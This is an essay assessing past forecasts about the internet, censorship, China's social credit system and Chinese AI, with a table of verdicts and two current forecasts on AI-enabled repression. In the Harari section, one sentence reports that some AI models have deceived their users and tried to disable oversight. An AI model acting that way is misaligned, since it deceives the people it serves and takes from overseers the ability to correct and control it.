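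Clinton argued that the Party would have fewer ways to control people's lives as state firms shrank. For decades, most Chinese city dwellers had lived in state housing, worked in state factories and shopped in the factories' stores. He admitted that trade would not create a free society overnight or guarantee reform, but he also said that economic innovation and political empowerment would "inevitably go hand in hand".

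Much of what Clinton described happened. State firms laid off tens of millions of workers, and the number of internet users, which he put at about 9 million, grew to more than 1.1 billion. For some years, political change seemed to follow too. In 2003 a young migrant named Sun Zhigang died in custody in Guangzhou, and after a newspaper report spread online, the government abolished the detention system used to hold him. In 2011, an observer might have judged Clinton's forecast half right.

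The prediction looks much worse now. The Party lost the control it had through factory housing, but it gained another means of control in phone numbers and online accounts tied to identity cards. Clinton had quoted Martin Lee, the leader of Hong Kong's Democratic Party, who saw the trade deal as the best long-term hope for China. In 2021 a Hong Kong court convicted Lee over an unauthorised protest.

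The Register's *Google's Schmidt predicts end to global censorship in a DECADE* (2013) quotes Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, as seeing "a real chance that we can eliminate censorship" within ten years. Censorship had not ended by November 2023, when the ten years were up. China had issued new content rules for chatbots a few months earlier.

Schmidt's prediction relied on encryption, which protects a message only from people who lack the key. Chinese companies can read what users send through their apps. Google co-founder Sergey Brin had already given up on a similar prediction in 2012, saying that in some areas the genie had gone back into the bottle. In the same lecture, Schmidt correctly predicted that government surveillance would survive in some form, but NDTV reported the opposite in its headline, *Google's Schmidt predicts end of government censorship, spying within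 a decade*.

### Two early dissenters

In *Open Networks, Closed Regimes*, Kalathil and Boas (2003) examined the internet in eight authoritarian countries. They objected to treating the technology as inherently political. Ronald Reagan, for example, had said in June 1989 that the microchip would bring down totalitarianism as David brought down Goliath. Kalathil and Boas instead asked who was using the internet in each country, what they used it for, and how that use could change politics.

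Researchers found that China's government had planned early for control of the internet. From 1996 it required all international connections to pass through a few state-controlled networks. Internet entrepreneurs, whom many foreigners expected to demand freedom, mostly wanted to make money and stay on good terms with officials. In 2002 more than a hundred of them signed a pledge of "self-discipline". Online government services were also likely to make residents more satisfied with the state.

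Kalathil and Boas concluded that the state's efforts to steer the internet's political effects were "for now, succeeding", but warned that wider access could make the government more vulnerable later. The state's success lasted far longer than they had claimed to foresee. The 2022 protests, which people joined after seeing videos on their phones, give the warning some support.

In *Whither Internet Control?* (2011), the writer Evgeny Morozov predicted that governments would make internet companies do the censoring, favour national platforms over American ones and use software to search video. China now does all three. He had good evidence for the third, since researchers at UCLA, with some Chinese funding, had built software that wrote searchable descriptions of surveillance footage. Twenty Chinese art graduates had labelled more than two million images for it. Ürümqi had 47,000 surveillance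 cameras in mid-2010, and the total was expected to reach 60,000 by the end of the year.

In *The Net Delusion*, Morozov also explained why databases would make surveillance cheaper. A KGB officer had described how bugging a single flat took three teams. About six people went in, drilled a hole behind the wallpaper and had an artist hide the damage. A computer can record everything someone types without any of this work.

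Morozov deserves somewhat less credit than his correct predictions suggest, because he was partly describing things that governments had already begun to do. He also underrated plain censorship. He thought it was too blunt and too easy to get around to be the best weapon against online communities, but it has remained one of China's main weapons. Still, Morozov, Kalathil and Boas did much better than Clinton and Schmidt, mainly because they studied what officials and companies were doing with the technology.

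### The endgame of 2015

The political scientist David Shambaugh had described the Party in 2008 as reasonably strong and resilient, so his next forecast surprised his colleagues. Shambaugh (2015), in *The Coming Chinese Crackup*, declared that the endgame of communist rule had begun. He gave five signs:

- Rich people were leaving or preparing to leave.
- Repression had intensified, which he took as a sign of fear.
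- Even loyal officials were only pretending to believe the propaganda.
- Corruption was too deeply rooted for Xi's campaign to remove.
- Economic reform had stalled.

He gave no date, but said the end would be near when censors and security agents stopped enforcing the Party's orders strictly or began to sympathise with dissidents. Nine days later, in The New York Times' *Q. and A.: David Shambaugh on the Risks to Chinese Communist Rule* (2015), he said they showed no sign of this yet, and that his views were more nuanced than the headline. A year later, he told Andrew Browne of The Wall Street Journal that the decline would take years and perhaps decades, which makes his prediction almost impossible to disprove.

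ChinaFile published replies from other China specialists. The economist Arthur Kroeber thought Xi's government was forceful and adaptable, and noted that registrations of new private businesses had risen by 45 percent the year before. He also called the flow of money out of China modest, but the country's foreign reserves fell by about US$500 billion in 2015. Shambaugh's first sign was therefore real, but the government dealt with it by making it much harder to take money abroad.

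The sociologist Ho-fung Hung agreed with Shambaugh that there were cracks in the regime, but thought China might instead become "North Korea lite", a suffocating dictatorship that keeps control while society loses its dynamism. He was right about the tighter control, but China's AI and robot makers suggest that its society is still dynamic.

The Party's survival since 2015 supports Kroeber's view but does not settle the argument, because most autocracies survive any given decade. Even if its risk of collapse had been 10 percent a year, which is very high, the Party would have had a 28 percent chance of lasting twelve years.

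Shambaugh made two other claims that are easier to score. He rejected the hope that Xi would turn to political reform later in his term, and he was right. He also wrote that China would "never" become an innovative society unless it relaxed political control. China has since tightened control, and it rose from 29th place in the UN's Global Innovation Index in 2015 to 10th in 2025.

Levine (2015) notes in *Is China Cracking Up* that the lawyer Gordon Chang had already called the end of Party rule inevitable in a 2001 book. Chang expected it by 2011, and in 2011 he moved the date to 2012. His forecast was worse than Shambaugh's but more useful in one way, because he gave dates and everyone could see that he was wrong.

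### One score for every citizen

In June 2014 the State Council published a plan to build a "social credit system" by 2020. The plan covered government, business, the courts and social life, and aimed to make people and organisations keep their promises and obey the law. It called for shared records, rewards and punishments, but did not propose a single score for each citizen.

Many foreign journalists and politicians expected China to introduce a national social credit score. In October 2018 the US vice president, Mike Pence, said China's rulers aimed to have an Orwellian system by 2020 that would control nearly every part of life, and called it the "Social Credit Score". For this forecast to count as correct, China had to have a national score that covered all adults and affected their daily lives. It had no such score at the end of 2020 and has none now.

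The reports had mixed up several real scoring schemes. In 2015 Ant Group launched Sesame Credit, which scored users of its payment app from 350 to 950. But this was a voluntary commercial product, and the central bank later refused to license it as a personal credit bureau. The small city of Rongcheng gave each adult 1,000 points, then added points for good behaviour and deducted them for bad behaviour. A few other cities ran similar schemes, though these often had little effect on people who ignored them.

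The harshest part of the social credit system is a court blacklist, which doesn't use a score. It lists people who could obey a judgment, usually by paying a debt, but don't. By the end of 2018, the authorities had blocked 17.5 million attempts to buy air tickets and 5.5 million attempts to buy high-speed train tickets. This is a serious restriction on many people, but it depends on a court judgment, not on what they post online or who their friends are. Much of the rest of the system keeps records on companies. In December 2020, the month by which the universal score was due, the State Council told local governments to stop inventing punishments that had no legal basis.

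Scholars have begun to ask what AI would add. IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026) reports on an October 2026 study by Lin Jianxing, a doctoral candidate in law at Sichuan University. He found that agencies and local governments run a variety of systems, and that only a few cities rate residents' behaviour. Some systems also rate government agencies and officials.

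Lin Jianxing thinks AI could help officials predict risks and direct aid, citing a platform in Anhui province that combines records to find poor people who may need welfare. But he warns that if governments build detailed profiles from people's online and offline activities, rating could turn into surveillance of behaviour. Even a rating with no formal legal force can affect someone's loans, health care or access to government programmes. Lin's claim is more modest than Pence's and describes what exists much more accurately.

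### Harari's data-processing argument

In the same month as Pence's speech, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued more broadly in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018) that AI would help dictators. He compared political systems to ways of processing data. Democracies spread information and decisions among many people, while dictatorships concentrate them. In the twentieth century nobody could process all the information in one place, so Soviet planners made worse decisions than American companies and voters.

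Harari argued that AI might turn this handicap into a decisive advantage for dictatorships, because machine learning improves with more data. A government that pooled all its information about a billion people could train better algorithms than one that protected privacy and had only partial records on a million.

Harari's prediction has not come true so far, for three reasons. He assumed that a dictatorship would have its data in one place, but Chinese government offices have struggled for more than a decade to share theirs. Language models also learn mostly from text that anyone could collect, so American companies did not need a billion people's medical records. And better data would not have made Xi drop zero-covid sooner if he did not want to hear that the policy was failing.

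Harari's own essay gives an example of what can go wrong. In 2017 Israeli security forces arrested a Palestinian labourer who had posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer with the words "Good morning", which Facebook's software had translated as "Hurt them".

The predictions in his essay are still hard to prove wrong because he wrote "may" and "might" and allowed the rest of the century for them to come true. He had better grounds for expecting AI to help powerful people watch others. His claim that AI would probably always obey its human masters already looks mistaken, since some models have deceived their users and tried to disable oversight.

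### Would censorship hold back Chinese AI?

Until 2022, many people shared Harari's view that plentiful data gave China an advantage in AI, but the release of ChatGPT changed their minds. Yale economist Roach (2023) argued that language models benefit from the free flow of ideas, which put China's leaders in a difficult position.

Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) made the fullest case in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, a Foreign Affairs article of June 2023. They wanted to show that the United States could regulate AI without handing the lead to China. Chinese researchers had told them that the country's language models were at least two or three years behind, and they concluded that China trailed by "years, not months". They expected several things to hold it back:

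- **Research:** Chinese laboratories mostly reworked ideas from abroad, like a slower cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream.
- **Chips:** 17 of the Chinese models they examined used chips from the American company Nvidia, and only three used Chinese ones.
- **Censorship:** Companies could not control a model's answers precisely, so they had to make it less useful to keep it safe. One Chinese chief executive joked that models could not even count to ten, because eight and nine might suggest 1989.
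- **Regulation:** The strict draft rules of April 2023 threatened to slow companies down.

This was largely right as a description of mid-2023, but it soon went out of date. Baidu had launched its Ernie chatbot with recorded examples instead of a live demonstration, and early users found it mediocre. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, which was first released in September 2024. If Chinese models were two years behind in June 2023 and four months behind in January 2025, they had covered about 39 months of American progress in 19 months. The comparison is rough, since R1 was strongest in mathematics and programming.

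Regulators removed one of the obstacles within weeks by softening the draft rules. American limits on chip exports also did less harm at first than people expected. Singer and Sheehan explain that Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and that Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the limits.

Censorship handicapped Chinese AI much less than predicted because companies could train a capable model first and restrict its political answers afterwards. These restrictions make a model worse at discussing Tiananmen but hardly affect its ability to fix a program. An early dissenting article in the South China Morning Post, *Risk of censorship to China's AI leadership ambitions is overblown*, was more accurate than the predictions it disputed. It cited models for industry, AI's importance to Beijing and the ingenuity of Chinese firms.

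The argument about research has held up best. As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from American companies, and the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind. Chinese laboratories have stayed this close partly through distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. But they don't only follow, since researchers abroad have copied training methods that DeepSeek developed. DeepSeek also reportedly had trouble training on Huawei's chips, which suggests that hardware still matters too.

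Toner and her colleagues acknowledged that Chinese AI might "turn a corner", and they were right that it would not surge ahead of America's. But they mistakenly treated obstacles as fixed when companies and officials were working hard to remove them.

### Why the forecasts failed

| Forecast | What would have counted as success | Deadline | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton, 2000 | The internet makes China politically freer | None | Wrong, after some early signs in its favour |
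| Kalathil and Boas, 2003 | The state keeps steering the internet's political effects | "For now" | Right |
| Morozov, 2011 | Control moves to companies, national platforms and searchable video | None | Mostly right |
| Schmidt, 2013 | Governments can no longer censor | 2023 | Wrong |
| Shambaugh, 2015 | The Party falls after a long decline | None | Open on collapse, wrong on innovation |
| Pence and others, 2018 | Every citizen has a single national score | 2020 | Wrong |
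| Harari, 2018 | Central data gives dictatorships a decisive advantage | This century | Open, with little support so far |
| Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023 | Chinese language models stay years behind | None | Right when written, wrong by 2025 |

Several of these forecasters mistook a plan or an announcement for a working system. Social credit is the clearest case, but people make the same mistake about AI models. In 2021 Forbes called a Chinese model, WuDao 2.0, "bigger, stronger, faster" because it had ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3. Toner and her colleagues pointed out that the figure came from combining several models. Such claims spread easily because officials want to look effective, companies want customers and foreign critics want something alarming.

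Another common error was to expect a technology to push politics in only one direction. People used their phones to spread videos of the Ürümqi fire, and the police used the same phones to identify who had come to the protests. Harari noted that people had once expected the internet to free everyone from central authority, but he too expected AI to push politics in only one direction.

Forecasters also tended to assume that one side would act and the other would not respond. Clinton did not allow for censors learning, nor Shambaugh for the government finding a remedy. According to Singer and Sheehan, China's leaders loosen control to help companies grow when they feel technologically weak, then tighten it again when they feel strong. Knowing this pattern would have helped with the 2023 forecast. A forecast that assumes rules will keep moving in their current direction will miss these reversals.

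All these mistakes are harder to notice when a forecast has no date. Peter Mattis, another specialist who replied to Shambaugh, distinguished predictions, which include a time and a trigger, from foreseeable events, which are possibilities people should prepare for. Shambaugh's endgame was foreseeable in this sense, but he presented it more like a prediction. Some forecasters were also promoting a policy. Clinton needed votes for a trade bill, so his forecast only had to sound convincing until the vote.

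These few forecasts became famous partly because they were bold, so the share that failed is a poor measure of how often experts are wrong. They also do not show that sceptics are usually right. Sceptics were right about the internet but wrong about how long Chinese AI would lag.

### Two current forecasts

Lin Jianxing's warning about social credit does fairly well on these checks. He starts from systems that exist, admits that they are fragmented and expects AI to bring benefits as well as dangers. He says less about how people would adapt. If a city rewards volunteering, for example, residents may volunteer for the points, and their scores will then be less informative. The central government might also restrict local schemes again, as it did in 2020.

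His warning has no deadline, but it could easily be turned into a testable prediction: by the end of 2030, at least ten Chinese cities will use AI to rate residents partly on their online behaviour, and those ratings will affect access to loans or public services. Researchers could check this against published rules, tenders or court cases. Ratings in welfare and lending seem much more likely than a national score, because offices already have the records and a practical reason to use them.

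The other, more dramatic forecast comes from a paper on American competition with China, which Quantum Zeitgeist summarises in *Distillation Attacks Let China Nearly Match US AI Models*. The paper warns that AI will soon be powerful enough for governments to repress citizens on an unprecedented scale, and it identifies the Chinese Communist Party as a particular concern.

This forecast has better support than the prediction of a universal score had in 2018, because Chinese intelligence officers already use language models to run thousands of investigations a month. But "powerful enough" describes what AI could do, so the forecast could come true without any increase in arrests. "Soon" sets no date for checking it, and "unprecedented" is a hard standard to meet in a country that interned perhaps a million people in Xinjiang with much cruder software. The forecast also omits how the targets,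 the companies and the Party's own officials would respond.

A testable version of this prediction would name a year and something visible. Weber's prediction that robots will arrest dissidents is bolder but easier to check. For desk work, a good test would be whether by 2030 Chinese police question many more people for political reasons than they do now, with fewer officers. The number of officers is fairly easy to estimate, but without the number of people questioned, which is harder to estimate, both sides could still claim in 2030 that they had been right.
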